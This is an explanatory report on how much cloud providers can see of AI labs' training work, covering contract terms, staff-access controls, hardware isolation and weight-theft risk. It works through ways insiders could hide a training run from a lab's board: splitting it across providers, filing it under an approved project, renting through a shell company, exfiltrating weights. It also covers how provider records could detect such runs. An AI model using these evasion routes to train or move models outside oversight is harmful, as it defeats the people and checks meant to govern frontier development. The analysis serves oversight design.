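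Embedded engineers probably learn the most about a lab's current work, because they spend months with the people doing it. Chip and cluster designers may know more about the lab's long-term technical plans. Engineers who investigate slow jobs can learn a model's type and parts of its software, but usually only for jobs that have gone wrong. Technicians who replace parts learn the least, although they may handle more faults than anyone else.

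A large secret training run would also break down. At the failure rate Dong and colleagues reported, a three-week job filling their cluster of roughly 10,000 GPUs would have about 300 to 690 critical failures. If an engineer had to investigate each one, the provider's staff would work on the job many times a day. But Dong and colleagues say training jobs can now recover from almost all types of failure without human help. As diagnosis improves, fewer people at the provider have a reason to look at a particular job.

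Cloud providers share information about faults most widely among their own staff. Azure keeps users' descriptions of faults, stack traces and its engineers' later discussions, and Yang and colleagues turned a year of these records into a database for diagnosing new incidents. Providers also share some information with other companies. When Alibaba's engineers found that a bug in a network card was slowing down training, they reported it to the manufacturer, which needed to know how to reproduce the bug but not which model the customer had been training.

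Design knowledge also spreads, because the provider can build it into products for other customers. In one internal document that FTC staff read, a provider said it expected its work with a lab to improve its chips, networks, software and data centres. Hundreds of people might eventually use a lesson about connecting accelerators without knowing which lab it came from.

Engineers have less reason to pass on news of a particular unreleased model. An embedded engineer might tell a manager that a training run was late because the provider had to find more machines, but the people who maintain the power supply could do their jobs without hearing about it.

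## What limits the provider's view

Contracts usually forbid a provider's engineers from freely opening files on the machines they maintain for a lab, and some hardware makes this very difficult. With that access, they could learn far more about the lab's work. Labs also divide their work between several suppliers, so even a provider that saw everything on its own machines would see only part of what a lab was doing.

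### Standard terms for content and usage data

Under its standard customer agreement, last updated in June 2026, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, may access or use a customer's content only to maintain or provide its services, or to comply with the law or a binding government order. It may disclose the content to a government or anyone else only if the law or such an order requires it, and it must tell the customer about the demand unless that would be illegal. An engineer could therefore look at a lab's files to repair a fault, but not to find out what the lab was training. AWS also prohibits its staff from accessing customer data remotely, even for maintenance, with limited exceptions.

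Google's terms are similar. Google Cloud's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)* allows Google to process customer data to provide, secure and monitor its services, and as the customer instructs. Employees and contractors may see the data only as strictly necessary for those purposes, and must keep it confidential. Google also accepts no duty to search customer data for information that falls under particular legal requirements. That clause is in the part of the addendum about data breaches, but it illustrates how a provider can keep its promises to a lab without ever opening the lab's files.

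Usage data have less protection. Under its service terms of May 2026, AWS may use information about how customers use its services to improve those services. It promises not to use a customer's content, or usage data identified with the customer's account, to compete with that customer. Anthropic warned investors about a similar misuse. The promise limits how Amazon uses the records, but Amazon still has them, and the promise doesn't cover figures that combine many customers.

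AWS also excludes names, tags and access rules from its definition of content, and advises customers not to put anything confidential in them. If a researcher tagged a group of machines "reward-model-test", the tag would not have the protection that covers the files on those machines. The provider might learn more about the job's purpose from the tag than from any power reading.

Customers must also give AWS information about their content when it reasonably requests it to check that they are following the agreement, and must help trace faults that their content may be causing. AWS could use such a request to investigate a customer it suspected of mining cryptocurrency, which the terms forbid. But the terms do not cover whether a lab's board has approved a training run.

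These are all standard terms, which apply to customers who haven't negotiated their own. AWS's service terms allow for a separate agreement, and a lab that spends tens of billions of dollars has almost certainly signed one. Most of these contracts are unpublished. A lab may have negotiated stricter privacy than an ordinary customer gets, or given up some privacy in return for investment, as OpenAI did when it gave Microsoft rights to its research.

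### Approvals and logs for staff access

Microsoft and Google let customers check that staff follow the rules. According to Microsoft, most support work on Azure doesn't require access to customer data. When it does, customers who have switched on Customer Lockbox are asked for permission first. Lockbox is free for customers with a suitable support plan (Wes Miller, *Azure Lockbox Helps Customers Control Data Access by Microsoft*, 2026).

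Suppose a lab's job keeps crashing and someone at the lab opens a support ticket. A Microsoft engineer first tries standard tools and the data Azure generates. If these aren't enough, the engineer asks an internal system for temporary extra permissions. The system checks how much the engineer wants to access and how securely they logged in, and it may also require a manager's approval.

If the repair requires customer data, Lockbox emails the people at the lab who can approve access. They can read the original ticket before they decide. If they approve, the engineer gets access for a fixed period. If nobody answers within four days, the request expires. The lab's logs record the request and the decision.

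Lockbox doesn't cover all access to customer data. Microsoft can skip it in an emergency, such as a major outage or an investigation of a security incident or abuse, though it says such emergencies are rare and mostly don't require customer data. An engineer may also see customer data by accident, for example while recording network traffic to find a fault, but Microsoft says this seldom reveals much. Legal demands from outside Microsoft don't go through Lockbox either.

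Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Transparency* describes logs of what Google's staff do when they access customer data. Each entry gives the time, action, reason and resource affected, along with the employee's location and type of job. Customers who want to decide beforehand whether to allow access can use a second product, Access Approval.

These controls protect the lab from the provider, and they might also help people inside the lab notice a secret project. If a Google engineer opened a file from a project that the lab's security team had never heard of, the team could see the log entry and ask about it. But the people running the project might also be the ones who approve access requests and read the logs.

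Contract rules mainly keep a provider from learning a job's purpose, because most of the evidence for it is in the code and data. The provider can still tell from its own records and measurements that the job exists, how large it is and often what kind it is.

### Amazon's Nitro servers

Employees can break rules, so AWS also designed its servers to keep them out. On a conventional cloud server, the provider's management software shares the main processor with the customer's virtual machine, and an administrator can log in to it. In the Nitro System, AWS moved networking, storage and management to separate Nitro Cards, leaving only a stripped-down hypervisor on the main processor. A security chip protects the server's built-in software.

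According to AWS, nobody can log in to a Nitro server, read the memory of a customer's virtual machine or read the customer's encrypted storage. Engineers, including the most senior administrators, can maintain the server only through a limited set of commands, none of which gives access to customer data. AWS checks who is sending each command and keeps a log. It says that customers get this protection automatically on any Nitro server, without changing their code, and that its service terms include these controls.

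AWS hired the security company NCC Group to review the design. Redford and Kuan carried out the review in early 2023, concentrating on AWS's claims about the security of the maintenance commands. One of these claims, listed in AWS's own account of the review, is that no employee can install code directly on a server. The review is useful evidence that the software routes are closed, although AWS paid for it and it is more than three years old. It is less informative about someone who opens the server and attaches equipment to it. AWS guards against that partly by controlling who enters its buildings, as its *Nitro System security in context* describes.

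### Confidential computing on accelerators

Ordinary encryption doesn't protect data during computation, because a processor has to decrypt them first. Confidential computing fills this gap. AWS uses the term for Nitro itself, which isolates the customer's memory from staff. In the stricter form, the chip contains a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the provider's software can't read. It generally works like this:

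1. The lab encrypts its code, data and weights, and keeps the key.
2. The chip measures the software it has loaded and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer built into it. This step is called attestation.
3. The lab checks the signature and sends the decryption key only if the chip is genuine and is running the expected software.
4. The chip decrypts the material inside the protected area and does the computation there.
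5. The chip encrypts the results before they leave.

Hiding a large training run from the cloud provider is much harder than hiding work on a single chip, because anyone who could read the data passing between accelerators might learn a good deal about the model. Every accelerator would need to be verified as genuine, and the links between them would need to be encrypted too.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes encrypted links between accelerators as one way to protect weights and training data. The paper, which draws on a workshop of hardware and AI researchers, lists physical tampering, cost and the variety of cluster designs as open problems. A lab whose chips support confidential computing may therefore not have it across a whole training cluster. Confidential computing is easier to use for serving a finished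 model, which needs fewer chips at a time.

Even with full encryption, the provider still assigns the machines, supplies the electricity and runs the network.

| Information | Under standard contract terms | With Nitro or confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| Number of machines and hours rented | Visible | Visible |
| Power draw | Visible | Visible |
| Volume and timing of network traffic | Visible | Visible |
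| Names and tags on machines | Visible | Visible |
| Code, data and weights in use | Staff may look only for permitted reasons | Staff have no ordinary way to look |

A lab can disguise these signals only by adding to them. It could add fake internet traffic to make training look like a service for users, or run extra calculations to blur the pattern. But it can't reduce the computation, speed or network capacity below what the training needs, as Seferis and Fist (2026) point out in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*.

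Some physical signals reveal more than the size of a job. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2022 experiment in which Maia and colleagues worked out a neural network's structure from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable. Encrypting the memory wouldn't prevent this, but a provider would have to install sensors.

These technologies hide the purpose of a customer's work more thoroughly than contracts do. With only a contract in place, an engineer might still come across a strange file during an emergency repair, which is very unlikely on a machine whose data staff can't read.

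### A dispute over provider staff and stolen weights

Labs want this protection partly because a provider's staff could steal their models. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, published a post there titled *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. He argued that Anthropic was probably breaking the security promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safety measures the company would take as its models became more capable.

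For models at a level called ASL-3, the policy promised strong protection against most attackers trying to steal the weights, including "corporate espionage teams". Since May 2025, this promise had excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning insiders who had, or could request, access to systems that process model weights.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offered Claude through their own clouds, so Habryka inferred that the weights were on machines in many of their data centres. A senior executive at one of these companies could order a team to extract the weights. With the executive's support, the team could alter access logs and work on the machines undisturbed. Habryka thought a competent team would succeed without much difficulty, and concluded that Anthropic had promised protection against corporate spies but could not stop those at the companies hosting its models.

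Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections in cloud environments as it did everywhere else, and that he could not discuss particular partners. He later told Habryka that the May change dealt with Habryka's concern. Habryka took this to mean that Anthropic counted its providers' staff as insiders, which he called an "extreme stretch" of the word.

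Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, defended the broader meaning. He thought it natural to treat anyone with authorised access to the weights as an insider, even someone at another company, but he didn't include everyone who could reach the machines. He guessed that people without that authorisation would find the weights hard to steal, though he wasn't confident. He also doubted that executives would order such a theft, and said he would push for clearer wording in the policy.

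Habryka didn't think a theft was likely either. He estimated in the comments that there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and a 6 per cent chance that any of them would think it worth trying within a year. His main complaint was that readers of the policy would expect it to cover this case.

Another commenter pointed to Nitro, arguing that standing next to a server doesn't give anyone access to the data inside. Habryka answered that attackers with unlimited physical access have often succeeded. He added that Anthropic had itself published a paper on the protections that would be needed, most of which were not standard in data centres. The two arguments are compatible, because Nitro may well stop an administrator at a keyboard but not a skilled team that can take the server apart.

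The dispute was about what a provider could steal rather than what it normally sees. Karnofsky's replies suggest that some people at Anthropic's partners may have authorised access to weights, although he didn't say how many people or which models. Because the partners sell Claude, this access would probably be to released models rather than ones still in training.

The better a lab protects its models from theft, the less likely a provider is to discover by accident what a model is for. One commenter called weak security "the poor man's auditing agreement" because outsiders could examine the stolen weights if a lab were secretly developing a dangerous model. The commenter agreed that this was a terrible way to audit anyone.

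### Work spread over several suppliers

OpenAI rents from at least six cloud providers, and Anthropic from at least eight. Anthropic has built what its prospectus calls a "proprietary orchestration layer", software that decides which workloads run on which chips. Forlini reports that it works across different cloud providers and covers Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. The software keeps costs down and makes Anthropic less dependent on any one supplier.

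Splitting work among several suppliers also makes each supplier's records harder to interpret. If Anthropic's use of TPUs falls by a third in one week, Google can't tell whether Anthropic has finished a training run, moved it to Amazon or lost some customers. The orchestration software presumably has a much fuller record of Anthropic's jobs than any provider does. That record would be useful to Anthropic's own overseers, unless the people behind a secret project had started their job without using the software.

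Dividing work between suppliers mainly keeps each one from knowing the total scale of the lab's work. A provider can still measure a job that runs entirely on its own infrastructure as well as before, but it can't compare that job with the lab's other jobs. A job using 10,000 accelerators might be one of the lab's largest projects or a minor experiment.

A lab could also divide a single training run among several providers. Suppose a run needs 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the reporting threshold in the former US executive order. The lab could do a quarter of the work at one provider, save a checkpoint, copy it to a second provider and continue there, then do the same with a third and a fourth. Each provider would see 5 × 10^25 operations, half the threshold. Seferis and Fist call this compute structuring, by analogy with criminals who break up large bank transfers to avoid reports.

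The parts of a divided training run could also run at the same time and exchange updates over longer distances. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warns that advances in training across separate sites increase the risk of compute structuring and could make training runs harder to detect and shut down.

### Detecting a run split between providers

Seferis and Fist concluded that providers could probably detect such a run if they combined their records. They started from the proposal by Heim and colleagues to use cloud providers as intermediaries. They assumed that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, that each knows who its customers are, and that providers report large jobs to one another or to a central body, using customer codes in place of names if necessary.

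Each provider would first flag any job that might be training, based on its total computation, its speed and the network capacity between its machines. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest flagging jobs of about 10^24 operations or more, since a hundred jobs of that size would add up to a reportable run. The next step is to group the same customer's flagged jobs if they ran one after another, or ran together and exchanged a lot of data. If a group's total exceeded the threshold, somebody would inspect it. In the four-provider example, the combined records would show the full 2 × 10^26 operations.

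Seferis and Fist accept some false alarms because they consider an unnecessary inspection less harmful than a missed training run. The method also isn't designed to catch a developer who is willing to wait. They assume that a lab wants to finish a frontier model within about 18 months, and they would consider the method successful if evading detection took three years or more, because the model would be out of date by then.

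Rahman and Tajdari reached their conclusion by working through possible ways to evade the method. They did not test it on real providers' records. The method could fail if the separate parts of a run exchanged almost no data. In the experiments they considered, researchers had cut communication about 500-fold, but only for models with up to a billion weights, trained on four servers of eight GPUs each. Rahman and Tajdari add that the method depends on each provider recognising training on its own machines.

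The assumption about data sharing is the furthest from current practice. Seferis and Fist say that providers already collect most of the necessary data but share only part of it. Identifying customers is also harder when one provider rents from another. For example, CoreWeave may not know which lab is using one of its sites through Microsoft.

Combined records would be less useful for finding a secret project inside a large lab. At the speeds used in earlier examples, 100,000 accelerators perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days, so a lab training on that many all year would exceed the threshold about once a month through approved work alone. A small retraining job might not appear in the records at all, because 1,000 accelerators running for two days would perform about 7 × 10^22 operations, far below the level at which flagging starts.

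### Labs that run their own data centres

When a lab runs a job at a site that it or its parent company owns, as Meta, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind can, there may be no outside provider that knows the job exists. A power company can measure the site's total electricity use, and chip suppliers know how many accelerators they delivered, but neither has a good way to identify an individual job.

Anthropic is moving partway towards this arrangement through Anthropic Direct, to depend less on suppliers that are also its competitors. The partners that manage the buildings could still estimate how busy a site was from its power draw, but they might not run the network or record how Anthropic used each machine. If Anthropic ran those systems itself, its partners would know much less about individual jobs than Amazon or Google does now.

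Google's data-centre staff and the people who train its models are separate groups within the same parent company. A data-centre engineer could notice an unexplained job run by a small group at Google DeepMind, much as an engineer at an outside provider could. But if Google's chief executive were behind the project, the engineer would be working for the person who wanted to hide it.

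## Whether a provider would recognise a secret project

Bills, network records and repair tickets usually reach different people at a cloud provider, so no single employee would see everything the provider knows about a training run. In an invented example, a lab reserves 500,000 accelerators from one provider at $2 an hour each, and pays for all of them whether or not it uses them. A few insiders use 20,000 of the accelerators, or 4 per cent, for 60 days to train a model that secretly favours them. The lab's board and most of its researchers don't know about the run.

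### A run on machines the lab already rents

The run takes 28.8 million accelerator-hours, worth $57.6 million at the hourly price. But the lab's bill is flat, so it owes $1.44 billion for those 60 days with or without the run. The provider's account team sees no new charge and has no delivery to arrange. If it gets weekly figures on machine use, it might see use rise from, say, 88 per cent to 92. A lab's use could easily change that much when a big experiment ends or a new product attracts users.

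Data-centre operators have a better chance of seeing the run. At about one kilowatt per accelerator, it draws some 20 of the lab's 500 megawatts. Its power draw rises and falls with each training step, unless smoothing equipment hides this pattern. With traffic analysis like Huawei Cloud's, an operator might work out that these 20,000 accelerators exchange data mainly with one another, although the published tests used much smaller clusters. The operator would then know when the job began, how many machines it used and that it was probably training. The formula for estimating computation gives about 4 × 10^25 operations. But an operator who watches only for overheating and broken switches would see a healthy cluster.

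Support engineers hear about the run when it breaks. At the failure rate Alibaba Cloud reported, 20,000 GPUs would have roughly 1,700 to 3,900 critical failures in 60 days. Software can recover from almost all of these, but if one in a hundred needed an engineer, the run would produce 17 to 39 support tickets. The lab's other 480,000 accelerators would produce about 24 times as many. An engineer working on one of the run's tickets might learn from function names that the job used reinforcement learning, or notice that an unfamiliar person had reported the fault.

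| Provider's staff | Existence | Scale | Kind | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account team | Unlikely to know | Knows only that the lab has reserved 500,000 accelerators | Knows only that the lab trains and serves models | Hears about the lab's general plans |
| Data-centre operators | Can find out by analysing traffic | Can estimate 20,000 accelerators for 60 days | Can probably recognise training | Don't know |
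| Support engineers | Know if a fault needs a person | Know which machines failed | May learn the type of training | May see a project name |

If all three groups combined what they knew, they could describe a training job with a name like "test-14" that used reinforcement learning and ran on 20,000 accelerators for two months. The lab might well have several approved jobs that fit the same description.

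### The same run on new machines

The insiders would have a harder time if all 500,000 accelerators were busy and another team would notice if any were taken. They would then need the lab to rent 20,000 more. A provider may not want to set aside a cluster of that size for only 60 days. If it asked for a year's commitment, the lab would owe about $350 million at the same price.

If the lab ordered a separate cluster for the project, the account team would know how many machines it wanted and when, and might guess from the network it ordered that they were for training. Operators would also find the job easier to measure, because it would fill the whole cluster. Support engineers might spend days testing the new machines with the lab's staff before the run started.

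The provider would therefore know almost from the beginning that the job existed, how large it was and probably what kind it was. It still wouldn't have much reason to be suspicious, because a 4 per cent increase is small for a fast-growing lab. On Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI's capacity grew about seventeenfold in two years, which averages 12 or 13 per cent a month, or 4 per cent roughly every ten days. "More research capacity" would be a believable reason for the order.

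Insiders running a secret project would have more to fear from the lab's own finance and planning staff than from the cloud provider. A chief executive could probably satisfy those staff, but a few researchers acting alone would struggle to.

### The same run at a small supplier

The insiders might instead rent from a company that does no other work for the lab. If that company owned 40,000 accelerators, the run would occupy half of them. The contract might be the company's largest of the year, so its managers would probably follow the run closely, and its engineers would spend much of their time keeping it going. Nearly everyone at the company would know that a famous lab was training something large.

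However, they would have trouble judging whether this was unusual, because 20,000 accelerators wouldn't be many for a lab that had 500,000 elsewhere. The lab's main provider could make that comparison but wouldn't see the run. If the insiders copied an existing model with a trillion weights from its machines, about two terabytes would leave its network, which is a small amount for a company that moves training data and checkpoints between sites every day.

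The insiders could also rent the machines through another company they controlled. The supplier then might not know the lab was involved, and the lab would receive no invoice. But the insiders would have to find the $57.6 million themselves and get the weights out past the lab's security team, which looks for that kind of theft.

### Comparing the provider's records with the lab's

In each version of the example, the provider doesn't know what the lab's board and staff have heard about the run. It can't infer this from secretive behaviour, because a lab worried about theft might also let only a handful of people open an approved project's files.

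To recognise a secret training run, somebody would have to compare the provider's records with the lab's internal account of its projects. Embezzlement is similarly hard for a bank to recognise. If a finance director sends company money to an account he secretly owns, the bank sees an authorised person making a payment. Auditors can catch him by comparing the bank statement with the company's books and asking about any payment that appears only in the statement.

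Heim and colleagues also draw on banking, where rules against money laundering require banks to check who their customers are and keep records. They propose that providers verify what labs report to governments, which could expose a secret project by accident. If a lab's leaders didn't know about a run, they would leave it out of their report, and the provider's records wouldn't match the report. But the run in the example would be too small to report under a threshold of 10^26 operations, such as the one in the former US executive order.

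Comparing the total accelerator-hours supplied with the total accounted for would be a poor way to detect the secret run. The lab's 500,000 accelerators supply 720 million accelerator-hours in 60 days. If the lab's managers could account for 90 per cent of these, the remaining 72 million could be attributed to idle machines, crashed jobs and unrecorded experiments. The secret run needs only 28.8 million hours, so it could go unnoticed within that remainder.

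The provider could more usefully list every job that used at least 5,000 accelerators for at least a week. Each would take at least 840,000 accelerator-hours, so there could be at most 857 in the 60 days, and probably far fewer. A person who knew which projects the board had approved could realistically check that list.

The insiders could respond by logging their run under the name of an approved project. If the board had approved a project on 100,000 accelerators, they might take 20,000 of those and leave the project with 80,000, so the total would look right. The provider's network data, however, might show two groups of machines that never exchanged data. Real projects include side experiments, so this wouldn't prove anything, but the lab's overseers would know which job to ask about and which checkpoints to examine. If the insiders added their own data to the approved run instead, there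 would be only one job and the comparison would show nothing wrong.

The insiders might control the lab's job records, so a director or an outside auditor would need a separate list of approved projects. The main reason to involve the provider is that the insiders couldn't easily alter its records.

The comparison could wait until after the run. Heim and colleagues list investigating incidents afterwards as one use of a provider's records. If an employee reported the run a year later, a provider that had kept the data could check whether 20,000 accelerators had been busy at the time the employee described.

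### Microsoft's early knowledge of GPT-4

There doesn't appear to be a public case of a cloud provider discovering a training run that insiders had hidden from their lab. The closest cases involve other kinds of knowledge or customer. Companies announced these cases or journalists uncovered them, so they don't show how often a provider notices something odd and settles the matter privately, or how often it notices nothing.

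Microsoft knew about GPT-4 before the public did. It launched a chat version of its Bing search engine in February 2023, and five weeks later, on the day OpenAI released GPT-4, it revealed that Bing had been using an early version of the model all along. Microsoft knew because OpenAI wanted its help turning the model into a product. The case shows that a provider can know about an unreleased model and keep quiet, but it doesn't show that Microsoft would have found GPT-4 by watching its own machines.

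Microsoft also knew how large OpenAI's next training system was. At a conference in May 2024, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, compared the system behind GPT-3 to a shark, the one behind GPT-4 to an orca and the newest one to a whale, without giving exact figures. A company that builds a supercomputer for a customer knows its size, but can't tell from size alone whether the customer will use it for one flagship model or hundreds of smaller jobs.

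An episode from before GPT-4's release is closer to the problem of a secret project. Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in March 2025 that Microsoft had tested the model in India without approval from a safety board it ran with OpenAI. OpenAI's independent directors found out about the test only when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting.

In that case, the provider knew something important about a lab's model that the lab's directors did not. Microsoft ran the test itself, so the episode isn't evidence that a provider would notice a project hidden from it. But Microsoft had the two facts that mattered, since it knew about the test and had members on the safety board that should have approved it. Even so, the directors found out through a chance conversation with an OpenAI employee.

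### The Israeli military's use of Azure

Microsoft's dispute over the Israeli military is a harder test of what a provider can recognise, because it concerned a use Microsoft said it didn't know about. In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Azure. The reporters spoke to 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and the Guardian obtained internal Microsoft documents. Three intelligence sources said the unit's collection had helped the military plan air strikes in Gaza.

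Microsoft had already investigated its work for Israel's defence ministry once. In May, Microsoft (2025) said it had reviewed documents, interviewed dozens of employees and hired an outside firm, and had found no evidence that the ministry had broken the company's terms of service. It added that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

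After the August report, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to lead a second review. On September 25, Microsoft's president told employees that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). The evidence included the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft then switched off some of the ministry's storage and AI services.

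The reviewers reached this result from Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, without opening any of the ministry's files. From these records they could tell that the work existed and something about its scale and kind. To learn what the work was for, Microsoft relied partly on the press. Smith thanked the Guardian and said that some of its sources had information that Microsoft couldn't access because of its privacy commitments to customers.

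Even a large amount of storage was hard to interpret. According to +972 Magazine, the leaked documents suggested that Microsoft held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands by July 2025, enough for about 200 million hours of audio. But dozens of army units had bought cloud services from Microsoft, and the reporters couldn't tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200. A Microsoft employee could also have known the total without knowing what the data was.

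Microsoft presumably had many of the same billing records during its first review. By the second, it also had what it called "additional and precise allegations", which named a unit, a type of data and a use, so the reviewers could check the records against them. A provider could do a similar check if somebody at an AI lab told it that a hidden run had started on a certain date on about 20,000 accelerators. Without such a tip, it would have the records but no particular reason to look for that run.

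### What Microsoft's staff reportedly knew

Some Microsoft staff were much better placed than its billing department to guess the purpose. +972 Magazine reported that a dedicated team of Microsoft engineers worked with Unit 8200, and that some of them had served in the unit. According to one internal document, the two organisations were in daily contact. The unit had also told Microsoft it intended to move up to 70 per cent of its data to Azure, including secret and top secret material.

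An intelligence source said that managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to be told exactly what the project was, but that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". The managers knew that the unit had run out of server space and that the files were audio.

Microsoft disputes this account. It told the reporters that it had not been aware of any surveillance of civilians or collection of their phone calls, and that its work with Unit 8200 concerned cybersecurity. The Israeli military said that Microsoft had not worked with it on storing or processing data, which is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's later finding about the ministry's storage in the Netherlands.

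Microsoft's head office may have known less than its staff in Israel. Globes' *Microsoft president*, published in August 2025, reported that senior people at Microsoft suspected some workers in Israel of concealing information during the first review. The following May, the general manager of Microsoft Israel, Alon Haimovich, left after an investigation. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that it examined a claim that local managers had not been fully open about how the defence ministry used Microsoft's systems. Several managers responsible for governance also left. Microsoft declined to comment on the article.

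In *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), the Institute for Human Rights and Business, a research organisation, blames the first review's mistake partly on the best-informed employees, who it says revealed the least. Microsoft hasn't publicly confirmed this. The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026) reported in June that the inquiry was over. In its final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft said only that the factual findings had not changed since September.

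If IHRB is right, a provider can't count on learning a job's purpose by interviewing the employees closest to the customer, who may have personal ties to the customer or want to protect a valuable account. An engineer working inside an AI lab could be in the same position, and might know that a project was odd but decide that it was none of the provider's business.

A secret project at an AI lab would be harder for a provider to recognise than Unit 8200's Azure project in one important way. The unit's commander at the time had championed the Azure project, so Microsoft didn't need to work out whether the unit's leaders had approved it. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, so it needed to know what the data were and how the unit used them. A provider could know exactly what a lab's model was learning and still not know whether the lab's board had agreed to the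 project.

A provider could learn more by asking a lab, though, than Microsoft could by asking the defence ministry. Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the services had followed the rules, but the ministry had good reason to defend a project it had approved. A lab's directors would want to hear about a training run that somebody had hidden from them, and could quickly tell the provider whether they knew of it.

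A provider would need to hear about a secret project quickly, because the insiders in the example would finish training their model in 60 days. Microsoft's engineers were working closely with Unit 8200 by early 2022, but Microsoft did not cut off the services until September 2025, more than three years later.

### Google's doubts about Nimbus

Microsoft said its privacy commitments limited what it could check. In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a contract to supply cloud services to the Israeli government, including its defence ministry. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) describes a confidential report in which Google's staff warned, a few months before the award, that the company would see little of what the customer was doing.

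The staff expected Google to have "very limited visibility" into how the government would use its software. Google also wouldn't be allowed to restrict which services and information the government moved to its cloud. Government customers could generally use the services for any purpose allowed by the laws that applied to them. A later internal report said that Israel could extend the contract for up to 23 years, and that Google would have little ability to leave.

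Google didn't answer The Intercept's questions about what Google could see, and repeated an earlier statement that its terms of service and acceptable use policy governed the contract. The Intercept reported that Israeli government documents contradicted this and described a secret, amended set of terms.

The first report was a forecast, so it doesn't establish what Google saw once the work began. Google would still have needed to know how much capacity to supply, for example. But the case suggests that how much a provider can see depends partly on what the customer negotiates. Google thought Israel's contract could bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google are more than 35 times that amount, so a leading lab may be able to negotiate considerable privacy too.

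The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in *Google and Amazon* (2026) that a company in Google's position shouldn't wait for definitive proof of misuse, and called such waiting "willful blindness". Its argument rests on specific warnings about a particular customer. A provider would usually have no such warning about an AI lab, and if it acted on the mere possibility of a secret project, it would have to question almost every large training run.

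The plans for Nimbus also included a team of Israeli Google employees with security clearances, who would receive information from the government that they couldn't share with the rest of the company. Microsoft has since said that it is reviewing how it oversees employees' security clearances in some countries. A lab could restrict information in a similar way by requiring the provider's embedded engineers to sign strict confidentiality agreements. Those engineers might recognise a strange project while their colleagues with the billing and network records didn't know to look for one.

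## Whether a provider that noticed would tell anyone

If an engineer at a cloud provider discovered that a lab was training a model the lab's directors didn't know about, the engineer would probably tell a manager, who would ask the provider's lawyers, and somebody senior would then decide whether to contact the lab, a regulator or nobody. No US law appears to require the provider to tell anyone, and it may stand to lose billions of dollars if it loses the lab's goodwill.

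### What the provider stands to lose

*Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) reports that Microsoft booked that amount as revenue in the financial year that ended in June 2026, including its share of OpenAI's own revenue. OpenAI also owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at that point. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft made another $10 billion from OpenAI in the next three months. That was about 11 per cent of Microsoft's total revenue. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) describes an analysis of how much of Microsoft's AI revenue comes from OpenAI.

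SpaceX depends even more on a single customer. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that "Customer B", which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5 per cent of SpaceX's revenue in the same quarter.

A provider wouldn't necessarily lose this money by asking the lab an awkward question. Anthropic can leave its contracts with Microsoft, Google and Amazon only if the supplier seriously breaches them, so it couldn't cancel the minimum payments over a question. The greater risk for the supplier is that the lab would choose someone else to build its next cluster. SpaceX's agreements are easier to leave, but SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that it could easily find other customers for the machines. While accelerators are scarce, a provider can risk annoying a lab.

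Telling an outsider the lab's secrets is riskier. If the provider broke a confidentiality clause, the lab might call this a serious breach and try to escape its minimum payments. Other labs might also rent elsewhere.

Providers that own shares in a lab have mixed motives. Zinner reported that Google bought about $10.0 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement signed in March 2026. Anthropic's agreements limit Google to 14.99 per cent of the company and Amazon to 12 per cent, though either can waive its own limit. A shareholder has good reason to warn the board, since anyone who secretly takes a lab's best model is taking it from the lab's owners. But it also has reason to keep the story out of the newspapers, because a scandal would reduce the value of its shares.

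Google, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX all develop their own models, so they might benefit from a competitor's scandal. This could make them quicker to speak up, but the lab's directors might not believe a warning from a rival.

Fear of lawsuits could also lead a provider to report a customer, or to avoid looking closely at what the customer was doing. A provider that knew its machines were helping somebody commit a crime might face claims for assisting. The US Supreme Court made such claims harder to win in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), when it held that Twitter, Facebook and Google had not aided a terrorist attack merely by failing to keep the Islamic State group off services open to everyone. A provider that supplied a lab in the ordinary way would probably have a similar defence, but it might lose that defence if its staff knowingly kept a criminal project running.

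### When the provider's own leaders are involved

An executive at the provider might also be one of the people behind the project, perhaps because they own shares in the lab or expect to use the finished model. The opportunity to hide a project is greatest where one company owns both a lab and its data centres, as Google does with Google DeepMind and SpaceX does with SpaceXAI, although nothing suggests that either company has done this.

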